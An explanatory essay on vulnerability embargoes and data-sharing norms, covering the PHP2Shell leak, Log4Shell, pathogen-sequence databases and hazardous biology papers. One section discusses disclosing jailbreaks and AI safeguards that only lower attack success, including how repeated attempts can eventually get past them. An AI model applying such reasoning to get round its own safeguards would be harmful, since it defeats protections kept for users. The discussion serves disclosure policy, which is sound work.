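Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in computer processors that let one program read another's memory. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm, and other researchers found them independently. The companies kept them secret for seven months, far longer than Project Zero's usual deadline. But Linux developers had to prepare their fix in code that anyone could read, and outsiders noticed a large, hurried change with little explanation. In late December 2017 a public message from an AMD engineer revealed more. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January. The next day Erik Bosman, a researcher in Amsterdam, posted evidence that he had reproduced the attack, and the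 companies disclosed the flaws six days earlier than planned.

Intel had limited who knew about the flaws, which probably helped keep them secret for longer but left others unprepared. FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

The Wi-Fi flaw affected WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks. Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, told some vendors in July 2017, and CERT/CC told many more in late August. OpenBSD, another free operating system, was one of the first to hear. Its founder, Theo de Raadt, objected that writing a fix and then having to withhold it discourages volunteers. Vanhoef agreed to a quiet patch, which OpenBSD released 47 days before publication. OpenBSD had his permission, though people often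 describe the release as a broken embargo. Vanhoef later called his decision a mistake, because other people could have discovered the flaw by studying the patch. He said that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to publication.

Finders usually penalize a vendor they no longer trust by withholding early notice. The vendor then has less time to prepare, but its users bear most of the risk.

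### How the PHP2Shell secret got out

PHP2Shell is a pair of related flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Calif, a security firm, reported the first while auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. OpenAI reported the same underlying error on the same day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The fix changed about 200 files, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) that close to 100 vendors had agreed to a common release date.

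An embargo of this size is fragile even if nearly everyone is reliable. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only 37%. Finders add to the number of people who must keep it. Katie Moussouris, who helped coordinate the response to a major internet flaw in 2008, makes this point in *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). In 2008, the finder, Dan Kaminsky, asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Moussouris thinks the research community is now too large for polite requests to work.

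Better AI tools can make it easier to find a flaw from a small hint. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. That night, according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, Chainguard found the flaw using its own software, a leading AI model and a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. It joined the embargo the next day. Project Zero's early notices give a similar hint by naming the product, although they leave out how serious the flaw is, and some of the Apple products they list, such as "Image Frameworks", are less specific than "PHP". Project Zero judged in 2025, when models were weaker, that a product's name would not help attackers much.

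The two CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. PHP moved its release forward by a day, and then Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people who were trying to build an exploit, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Early the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time, Chainguard published packages containing the fix, so attackers could study it while almost everyone else was still waiting for it.

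Lorenc says that several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks by then, and that the usual guidelines allow early release once attacks have begun. Adermann says the vendors had reported only probing and attempted attacks, none confirmed as successful. They also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Barnes sides with the PHP Foundation, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

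InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, so the threat was real even if nobody had yet succeeded. But Chainguard gained at most a six-hour head start for people who used its packages, while the users of nearly 100 other vendors had to wait longer than attackers did. The vendors could have avoided some of the argument by agreeing beforehand what evidence would end the embargo and who would judge it.

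Nobody has shown that a desire for credit caused any of these leaks, but the incentives are clear. A security firm has good reason to prepare a video for the day its discovery becomes public, and a finished video can be released too soon. A distributor that ships a fix first advertises how quickly it protects its customers, although Lorenc points out that Chainguard's packages were free for anyone to use. It was also hard to say who was first, because PHP's own developers had seen signs of the problem in 2024, and Calif credited another researcher with discovering the flaw and building an exploit before its own report. Formal credit is easy to share because a CVE entry can list several finders, but press coverage is harder to share, and a company that stays silent while others talk may get none.

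### What attackers do with published flaws

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, studied how disclosure affects attackers and vendors. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers try. When a patch revealed a flaw that was not yet public, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, patching it reduced attacks. A patch is therefore a form of disclosure, which is why PHP's distributors needed to release their patches together.

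Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full public disclosure with more limited disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks did not change, so full disclosure mainly brought them forward to a time when fewer users had installed a fix. The effect was stronger when many flaws were reported, and Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may take advantage of overworked defenders.

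If that still holds, 2026 is a bad year for full disclosure. By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. At a constant share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 so far this year.

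When attackers exploit a flaw, they often start early. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck reported in January 2026 that, of the flaws it tracked as exploited in 2025, about 29% were exploited on or before the day they were published. Publication cannot have started the attacks on those flaws, and earlier publication might have helped defenders.

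Defenders have struggled to keep up with attackers for years. In about nine of the 15 months covered by one analysis of exploit code, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them (Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*). AI is now shortening the time from patch to exploit. Volker Dusch, who works on PHP's security, told Barnes that anyone can turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster than before. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began shortly after the patches came out.

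Yet by the end of October the expected wave of website hacks had largely not happened (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in late October that attacks had succeeded against honeypots but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. As far as he could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, reportedly had working exploits but kept them private. Dusch tested several that people had boasted about on social media and found they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. Chainguard's overnight success shows what a skilled team can do with a leading model, but most attackers evidently could not match it in the first week. Criminals who had a working exploit might also have kept it quiet.

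Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, partly because many run versions that PHP no longer supports. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### Is 90 days too long or too short?

A 90-day embargo makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw within 90 days. AI weakens that assumption. In an invented example, attackers with a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month would have about a 6% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo. If AI raised the monthly chance to 20%, they would have a 49% chance. In practice, Calif and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw on the same day, and Wiz, Chainguard and Trail of Bits also found it. They were not all working independently, since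 Calif was auditing PHP for an OpenAI programme and Chainguard had a hint. Even so, the rediscovery rate may now be higher than the roughly 9% that Atefi and colleagues found for browser flaws before these AI tools existed.

Maintainers complain that disclosure deadlines are too short. The PHP team needed 71 of its 90 days, even with full-time developers who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Between July and mid-October, the team also published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. A project with only volunteers could not have met the deadline, and a shorter deadline might have led to more incomplete fixes.

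Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found, many through its Project Glasswing, shows how large the backlog of unfixed flaws could become. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a completion rate of about 4%. The rate will look low for a while anyway, because some reports are recent and maintainers may fix flaws without the ledger showing it. But if Anthropic published every unfixed flaw after 90 days, attackers could learn of thousands of them at once.

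The two complaints are compatible. A deadline speeds up a vendor that could work faster but has other priorities, which probably describes many of the vendors that Arora and colleagues studied. A team already at full capacity cannot work faster, so a finder may help it more by sending a tested fix, paying for help or holding back minor reports than by setting a deadline. If finders earn credit for each flaw they report, they have little reason to do any of those things, although a CVE entry can also credit the person who writes the fix.

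### Log4Shell and reporting to the state

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December, before most users had a fix, and attackers around the world began using it within hours. Security companies later found signs of attacks from the first days of December, before the flaw was public.

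Chen had followed the normal procedure, but China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it had learned of the flaw only on 9 December, and from someone else. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a government partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

A Chinese regulation in force since 1 September 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days of learning about them. It also restricts what finders can publish before a fix exists, and bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. On a plain reading, Alibaba was allowed to tell Apache. The regulation only encourages people who find flaws in somebody else's product to inform the ministry, but the suspension suggested that a large company should treat this as a duty.

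A government that receives early reports of flaws could use them to protect its own networks or to spy. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4Shell in 2022, worried that the regulation could give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before anyone fixed them. The board found no evidence that this had happened with Log4Shell.

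A finder in China who reports to a foreign maintainer first now risks the penalty, while one who reports to the ministry first shares a secret with a party the maintainer may not trust. The maintainer's thanks are a weak incentive compared with the threat of the penalty. A foreign vendor that includes Chinese companies in an embargo also has to assume that the state may learn what they learn.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

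Unlike PHP's developers, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. It does not need to allow 30 days for people to install a fix, and no old versions remain in other people's hands. Attackers get no patch to study, although they can compare the model's answers before and after the change. Developers of models that anyone can download lack this advantage because they cannot patch copies already in use.

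An AI safeguard usually only makes an attack less likely to work, whereas a software patch can remove the error that made the attack possible. If 1% of attempts still got past a safeguard like Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer might notice and ban the account first. But publishing the technique after such a fix is still riskier than publishing a software flaw that no longer exists, so the date for releasing details could depend on whether tests show that variations still work.

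When the developer has nothing to fix in the model, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, the embargo has to last until other people are ready for the finding to be published. That can take far longer than 90 days, and an outside researcher with a similar finding would have to wait just as long to publish.

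## Case histories of pathogen-data sharing

Health officials usually want a laboratory that sequences a dangerous virus to share the sequence within days so that others can make tests and vaccines, but the laboratory may need months to write its paper. If it shares the sequence at once, a larger group elsewhere may publish the analysis first. Sharing can also hurt the laboratory's country, because companies may use the virus to make vaccines the country cannot afford, and other governments may turn away its travellers.

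### Indonesia withholds its samples

For decades, countries have sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The network used to pass the samples to vaccine companies and ask for little in return. H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country when, around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and then could not afford the vaccines.

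WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a form of benefit sharing. Countries send samples of potentially pandemic influenza viruses to WHO's laboratory network, and companies that want the samples sign a contract. A vaccine maker must accept at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, and their combined share is set at about $28 million a year. The vaccine commitments apply only in an influenza pandemic, and the last one began in 2009, so nobody knows how well companies would honour them.

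Indonesia could bargain because others needed its virus samples and could not easily get them elsewhere. But the contract covers physical samples, and a company that can work from a virus's genetic sequence may not need one. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty that lets countries set conditions on the use of genetic material from their territory, has a similar gap. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Accelerating the Use of Pathogen Genomics and Metagenomics in Public Health* (2025), a speaker explained that companies could use sequence data to avoid their obligations to share benefits. Some countries have extended their laws to sequences, but these laws typically cover only deals between one supplier and one user. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol's parent treaty, agreed that users of sequences should share the benefits and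 that access should stay open.

### What GISAID asks of its users

GISAID, an influenza sequence database launched in 2008, offers credit instead of vaccines to those who supply sequences. According to its *Database Access Agreement*, founder Peter Bogner led the drafting of the agreement between December 2006 and May 2008. This work overlapped with the Indonesian dispute.

Users must prove their identity and accept GISAID's agreement before they can use its data. GISAID warns that applicants with a Gmail address may wait longer than those with an institutional one. Users who publish results must acknowledge both the originating laboratory, which obtained the sample, and the submitting laboratory, which sequenced it. The agreement in GISAID (2011), written for influenza, also requires users to make "best efforts to collaborate" with the originating laboratory and to involve it in the research.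 It doesn't specify how long a user must wait for an answer, or what happens if the laboratory refuses.

Users may not pass the data to anyone outside GISAID, put it in another database or print a sequence in a paper. The other terms depend on this rule because a contract binds only those who accept it. If one user posted the data on an open server, everyone else could use it without crediting anybody.

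GISAID can suspend a user without notice, and can end the agreement for any reason or none with 30 days' notice. A user who objects has to go to arbitration in Germany. Contributors keep their rights in the data, but they give other users a royalty-free license and accept that companies may use the data to develop vaccines. The agreement does not entitle any country to a share of those vaccines.

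These terms seem to have reassured some reluctant governments. *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*, a *Nature* news article, describes several countries, including Indonesia, that feared companies would profit from their sequences without giving credit or sharing benefits, but then agreed to share them through GISAID. In March 2013, China posted H7N9 bird flu sequences on GISAID the same day it told WHO of the first three human infections.

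### Open databases and a time limit

The main alternative is a group of linked public databases that includes GenBank in the United States and the European Nucleotide Archive. Anyone can download the data anonymously and publish an analysis without asking the laboratory that supplied it. This helps people who build analysis tools but gives small laboratories little protection.

Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, lets contributors release a sequence to the open databases immediately or restrict its use for up to a year (Pathoplexus, 2025). Everyone can still view and download a restricted sequence, but nobody may use it in a publication without involving the contributors (PHA4GE, *Introducing Pathoplexus*). When the restriction ends, the sequence goes to the open databases. Nextstrain (2026), a project that maps how viruses spread and evolve, tells users they must cite restricted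 data through a permanent identifier and may have to offer authorship.

Suppose a hospital laboratory needs four months to write its paper on a sequence and a university group with more analysts needs one. If the hospital deposits the sequence openly on the first day, the university group can publish three months before it. To publish first under open rules, the hospital has to keep the sequence secret for more than three months. If the rules bar others from publishing on the sequence for a year, the hospital can share it on the first day and still publish first.

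| | Who can see the data | Conditions on publishing | When the conditions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISAID | Registered, identified users | Acknowledge the laboratories and try to collaborate | Never, unless the contributor also releases the data elsewhere |
| Open databases | Anyone | None that the database enforces | Not applicable |
| Pathoplexus | Anyone | None, or involve the contributors | After a year at most |

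Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, wanted GISAID to work more like Pathoplexus, with data moving to an open database after contributors had time to publish. GISAID replied that it had no plan to do this and that contributors could release their own data at any time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

### Where countries shared, and how fast

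During the COVID-19 pandemic, most countries preferred to share sequences of the virus through GISAID. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* (Ohlsen, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2022) reported that by March 2022 GISAID held 9.4 million sequences from 209 countries and territories, while GenBank held 4 million from 111. GISAID (2026) puts its total at 17.6 million and calculates that the average country shares 90% of its sequences nowhere else. That average gives Andorra's 393 sequences the same weight as the 5.4 million from the United States, so it is a better guide to what most governments prefer than to where most of the data is.

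Laboratories may have preferred GISAID for reasons other than its terms. Most other sequences were already there, and some laboratories probably followed instructions from their health ministries.

The number of deposits also doesn't measure how quickly sequences are shared. In *Are Countries Becoming Better at SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance?*, Mahanta, Saberwal and Sharma (2022) measured the time between taking a sample and submitting its sequence to GISAID.

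| | Median delay, 2020 samples | Median delay, 2021 samples |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 days | 9 days |
| Germany | 196 days | 15 days |
| United States | 156 days | 23 days |
| India | 159 days | 66 days |
| Saudi Arabia | 128 days | 198 days |
| United Arab Emirates | 209 days | 257 days |
| All samples | 85 days | 19 days |

The data ends in January 2022 and omits late-2021 samples that laboratories had not yet submitted, so submission in 2021 looks faster than it was. The effect was small for the largest contributors. Ohlsen and colleagues collected their data two months later and found median submission times for 2021 of 10 days for the United Kingdom and 24 days for the United States.

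All these countries submitted under the same GISAID terms, so the terms cannot explain why one took nine days and another more than eight months. Wealth explains some of the difference. In 2021 the median delay was 20 days in high-income countries and 98 in low-income ones. But the databases record only when someone took a sample and when someone submitted the sequence, so they cannot distinguish a laboratory that waited three months for chemicals from one that finished in a week and withheld the result.

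Chen, Azman and colleagues (2022), in *Global landscape of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance and data sharing*, looked for data that countries had held back by comparing the number of major-variant cases each government had reported with the number of sequences in public databases. Of 62 countries, 23 had shared sequences for fewer than half of their reported cases. This shortfall was more common among poorer countries (9 of 16) than rich ones (9 of 33). Some governments may have identified the Alpha variant with a quicker test that produces no sequence to share, which would exaggerate the shortfall. The researchers did not raise this doubt about Delta, for which 18 of 54 countries had shared sequences for fewer than half of their reported cases.

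*Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* examined 11,222 sequences of a seasonal influenza strain from samples taken in 2019. The sequences reached GISAID after 98 days on average, and only 11% arrived within four weeks. GISAID's terms gave contributors the same protection China had in 2013, but there was no emergency. Good terms may make a laboratory willing to share without giving it a reason to share quickly.

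### Omicron and the travel bans

In November 2021 researchers in Botswana noticed an unusual form of the COVID-19 virus. They told colleagues in South Africa and posted their findings on public servers within days. South Africa announced the new variant on 25 November. The next day WHO named it Omicron, and at least 23 countries imposed travel restrictions, many of them aimed at southern Africa.

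Ohlsen and colleagues found that laboratories in at least 38 countries had by then taken more than 1,000 samples that turned out to contain Omicron, but the public databases held only 76 sequences of it, from three countries. The bans therefore fell on the places that had reported the variant rather than on all the places that had it. According to another study that Ohlsen and colleagues cite, most countries that imposed bans did not change them after Omicron was spreading widely elsewhere.

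The scientists did get credit. Peiris pointed out that the South Africans shared their sequences immediately and still published important papers about them. But those papers didn't help hotel owners who had no guests. Because the scientists received most of the reward while the country as a whole bore the losses, a government in the same position might reasonably tell its laboratories to wait before sharing.

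It is hard to tell whether any government delayed sharing sequences for fear of travel bans. According to Ohlsen and colleagues, the share of sequences that reached the databases within 14 days of sampling fell between the Delta and Omicron waves from about 21% to 12% in upper-middle-income countries and from 18% to 8% in lower-middle-income ones, but barely changed in rich countries. Fear of travel bans could have caused the drop, but so could the enormous number of Omicron infections, which probably overwhelmed laboratories with less money and fewer staff.

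### Who controls GISAID

GISAID can enforce its terms because it can revoke users' access, and many of its critics think it has abused this power. In Science's 2021 article *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, a dozen scientists complained of unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. Many withheld their names for fear of losing access.

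Chinese scientists had uploaded sequences from a market in Wuhan to GISAID, and in March 2023 GISAID suspended members of an international team that had been analysing them. According to one member quoted by The Hindu, GISAID restored their access after they showed that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team. The geneticist Francois Balloux suggested that GISAID might value the trust of China's disease-control agency more than getting this analysis sooner. That could be a sensible choice, since scientists who feel cheated may stop sharing data. But people were waiting for evidence on how the pandemic began, and GISAID's access agreement was so vague that GISAID had to decide what counted as trying to collaborate.

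A month later *Science* published a longer investigation, which the South China Morning Post summarised. Scientists at Scripps Research in California had published a paper suggesting that the first public genome of the COVID-19 virus appeared on a virology forum, although GISAID claimed to have been first. Their GISAID data feed stopped the day the paper came out and stayed down for about a week. GISAID told them the cause was technical. A GISAID representative sent one of their colleagues a message that read "I warned you". GISAID denied ever retaliating against anyone, said it suspended people only over legitimate concerns about its terms, and promised a fair appeals process.

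GISAID was a party to the dispute over priority. An organisation that records who found what should probably not compete for the credit, because users cannot easily tell whether it is enforcing its rules or defending its reputation.

The next dispute was over data feeds, the bulk files that other groups use to build public tools for tracking variants. GISAID ended Nextstrain's feed on 1 October 2025, after nearly six years. A similar tool, outbreak.info, had lost its support in January, and another, CoV-Spectrum, stopped getting updates later in October. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives its reasons in four cases without naming anyone. One person had shared login details with others. One group had let its dashboard go out of date while still collecting data. Another had promised to show only summary figures but let people download details of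 more than 17 million viruses anonymously. GISAID added that all of them kept ordinary access to the database.

If the third allegation is true, GISAID had good reason to act, since free copying would have defeated the rule that protects contributors. In the fourth case, GISAID doesn't accuse Nextstrain of breaking any specific term. It complained instead that few people downloaded the regional data packages Nextstrain prepared. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, answered that the packages were a by-product and that the feed existed to keep Nextstrain's public map of the virus up to date. Nextstrain (2025) reported that more than 36,000 people had visited the map's page in seven months.

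GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and send back the results. GISAID says the developer first welcomed the offer but never followed up. Bedford and Neher objected that they change their methods constantly and want to keep their analysis separate from anyone else's. They explained in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) that by February 2026 they had given up on the feed and were relying on the open databases. Those databases have little data from the many countries that submit mainly to GISAID.

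Bedford and Neher also argued that credit is not zero-sum, because a popular tool that displays a laboratory's name brings the laboratory recognition without preventing it from publishing. This is true of acknowledgement but less true of priority, since an outsider may notice something in a public map and publish first.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex would extend the influenza bargain to other diseases and to sequence data. Under the agreement's main text, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready.

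Negotiators missed their first target of May 2026. Patnaik's *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (2026) calls sovereign control the crux of the design. Benefit sharing requires a record of who used a sequence, because nobody can hold an anonymous company to a contract, but scientists who build tools such as Nextstrain want as few barriers as possible. A database that identifies its users but lets them reuse data freely might satisfy both sides, and Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) argues for one under WHO's control. The article promotes its writers' own set of principles, but it also notes that governments run the main open databases and could cut funding or block access in a political dispute.

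Accounts of the September 2026 talks differ. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, describes calm discussions and growing agreement. But the countries had still not settled what a government must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, or even which pathogens the annex would cover.

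In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Later that month the countries recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Nearly twenty years after Indonesia's refusal, there is a working global system for exchanging samples for benefits only for influenza.

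### How far AI findings are similar

In a few cases, countries shared pathogen data after enforceable terms were in place. Indonesia and others accepted GISAID, and China quickly shared data through it in 2013. But nobody has compared similar laboratories under different terms, and the countries that shared fastest during COVID-19 also had the most money. Pathoplexus may eventually provide better evidence, because its contributors choose between open and restricted release. If many choose restricted release and upload sooner than they used to, concern about credit was probably part of what held them back.

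Someone who finds a jailbreak can have the same complaint as Indonesia. She hands over her work, a company uses it to improve a product it sells, and she may get nothing. Her bargaining position is weaker, though, because somebody else may find the same jailbreak, and withholding it until the company pays would look a lot like extortion.

Sharing a finding can also lead to restrictions on a developer, just as it led to travel bans on South Africa. The US government restricted Anthropic's models over the Amazon researchers' report. Credit for the researchers would not have made up for those restrictions, just as scientific papers did not make up for the travel bans.

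Pathoplexus lets everyone see the data and restricts only who can publish. This is safe enough for most viral sequences, which people use mainly to make tests and vaccines and to track outbreaks. An attacker gains little from the sequence of a virus that is already infecting thousands of people. Biologists have judged some experiments too dangerous to publish, but those are a different kind of finding. Pathoplexus's solution does not carry over to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is useful to an attacker as soon as he reads it. Protecting the finder's right to publish first would not stop him, so the restriction has to apply to who can see the jailbreak.

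GISAID restricts access to people who give a real name and accept its terms, but that would still let far too many people see a working jailbreak. Its main penalty is loss of access, which virologists fear because they need new sequences every week. That penalty wouldn't deter someone who reports a single jailbreak and never needs the database again. It could keep developers from leaking findings or taking credit for other people's work, because they would need a steady supply of warnings. But a developer that lost access would hear about new jailbreaks later than its competitors, and its users would be less safe in the meantime.

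## Case histories of hazardous biology findings

Some results in biology are as risky to publish as a working jailbreak. In three cases since 2011, researchers had to decide how much of such a result to publish. In a fourth case, researchers published a warning before anyone could build what they feared.

### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but nearly all had caught it from poultry. Nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. Health officials needed to know that it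 could, but the methods might help someone make a weapon.

According to Gottron and Shea's report for the US Congress, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), NIH did not know how sensitive the H5N1 results were until the teams submitted their papers. The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, and on its advice asked the researchers and journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the request non-binding and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

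The researchers reluctantly agreed, but the government never built the system. The World (2013) reported that Fouchier thought as many as 100 organisations would need the details. Export law was another obstacle. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from controls on weapons-related information, but only if scientists share it openly. The two teams lost the exemption by agreeing to hold details back. When the NSABB met again in March 2012, its foreign experts needed special export licences to read the revised papers and had to return their copies afterwards.

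Experts at WHO's own meeting in February had recommended publishing both papers in full. They worried that restricted access might conflict with the new Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, and that countries might stop sending virus samples if they could not see the results.

NSABB member Michael Imperiale told NPR that officials had said the details couldn't be shared with only some people, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after revisions. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term and might improve surveillance of the virus. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused almost immediately. Gottron and Shea point out that the board did not rank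 its reasons, so it is unclear how many members would still have chosen redaction if the access system had existed.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. The Dutch government had kept its own export controls in place, and Fouchier had to deal with them before *Science* published his paper on 22 June. Both teams got the credit they would have had anyway, but several months later. The NSABB again asked the government to build a system for controlled access. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

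### Who needed the horsepox paper?

That system still did not exist when David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta wanted to publish their synthesis of horsepox. The virus does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which was eradicated by 1980 and officially survives in only two laboratories. A private company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, had paid for the work because it hoped to sell horsepox as a smallpox vaccine. US advisers could put some pressure on the bird flu teams because the government funded those teams, but it had not funded the horsepox project.

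The team had made the virus by the summer of 2016. That November, Evans reported this to his fellow members of a WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. Kupferschmidt (2018) recounts in *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper* that *Science* broke the news in July 2017 and that the journal *PLOS ONE* published the paper on 19 January 2018.

University lawyers checked the horsepox manuscript, and four Canadian government agencies read it at the researchers' request, according to Noyce and Evans (2018) in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. A couple of journals rejected it, at least one mentioning security concerns, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). At *PLOS ONE*, about half a dozen reviewers discussed the risks by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside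 security experts. Their chairman, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus researcher who knew Evans well and served on the same WHO committee. The journal published the paper even though outsiders had written to ask it not to, or at least to hold back some details while a wider debate took place.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, observes that a paper can be published as long as one journal accepts it, however many others reject it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the whole horsepox project was another.

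Tonix benefited from publication. Its head, Seth Lederman, told NPR that without a paper the company had no way to communicate with investors and partners. An approved vaccine could also have earned Tonix a government voucher for faster drug review, which it could resell for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Inglesby argues that studying horsepox as a vaccine did not require publishing how to make it. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker.

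Commercial motives also affected the decision to make the virus. The paper described the only known natural sample as "unavailable for investigation". But Evans told NPR that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have supplied its sample for research, and that he had worried some forgotten restriction on it would stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Lederman said he had not known the sample was available, and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had.

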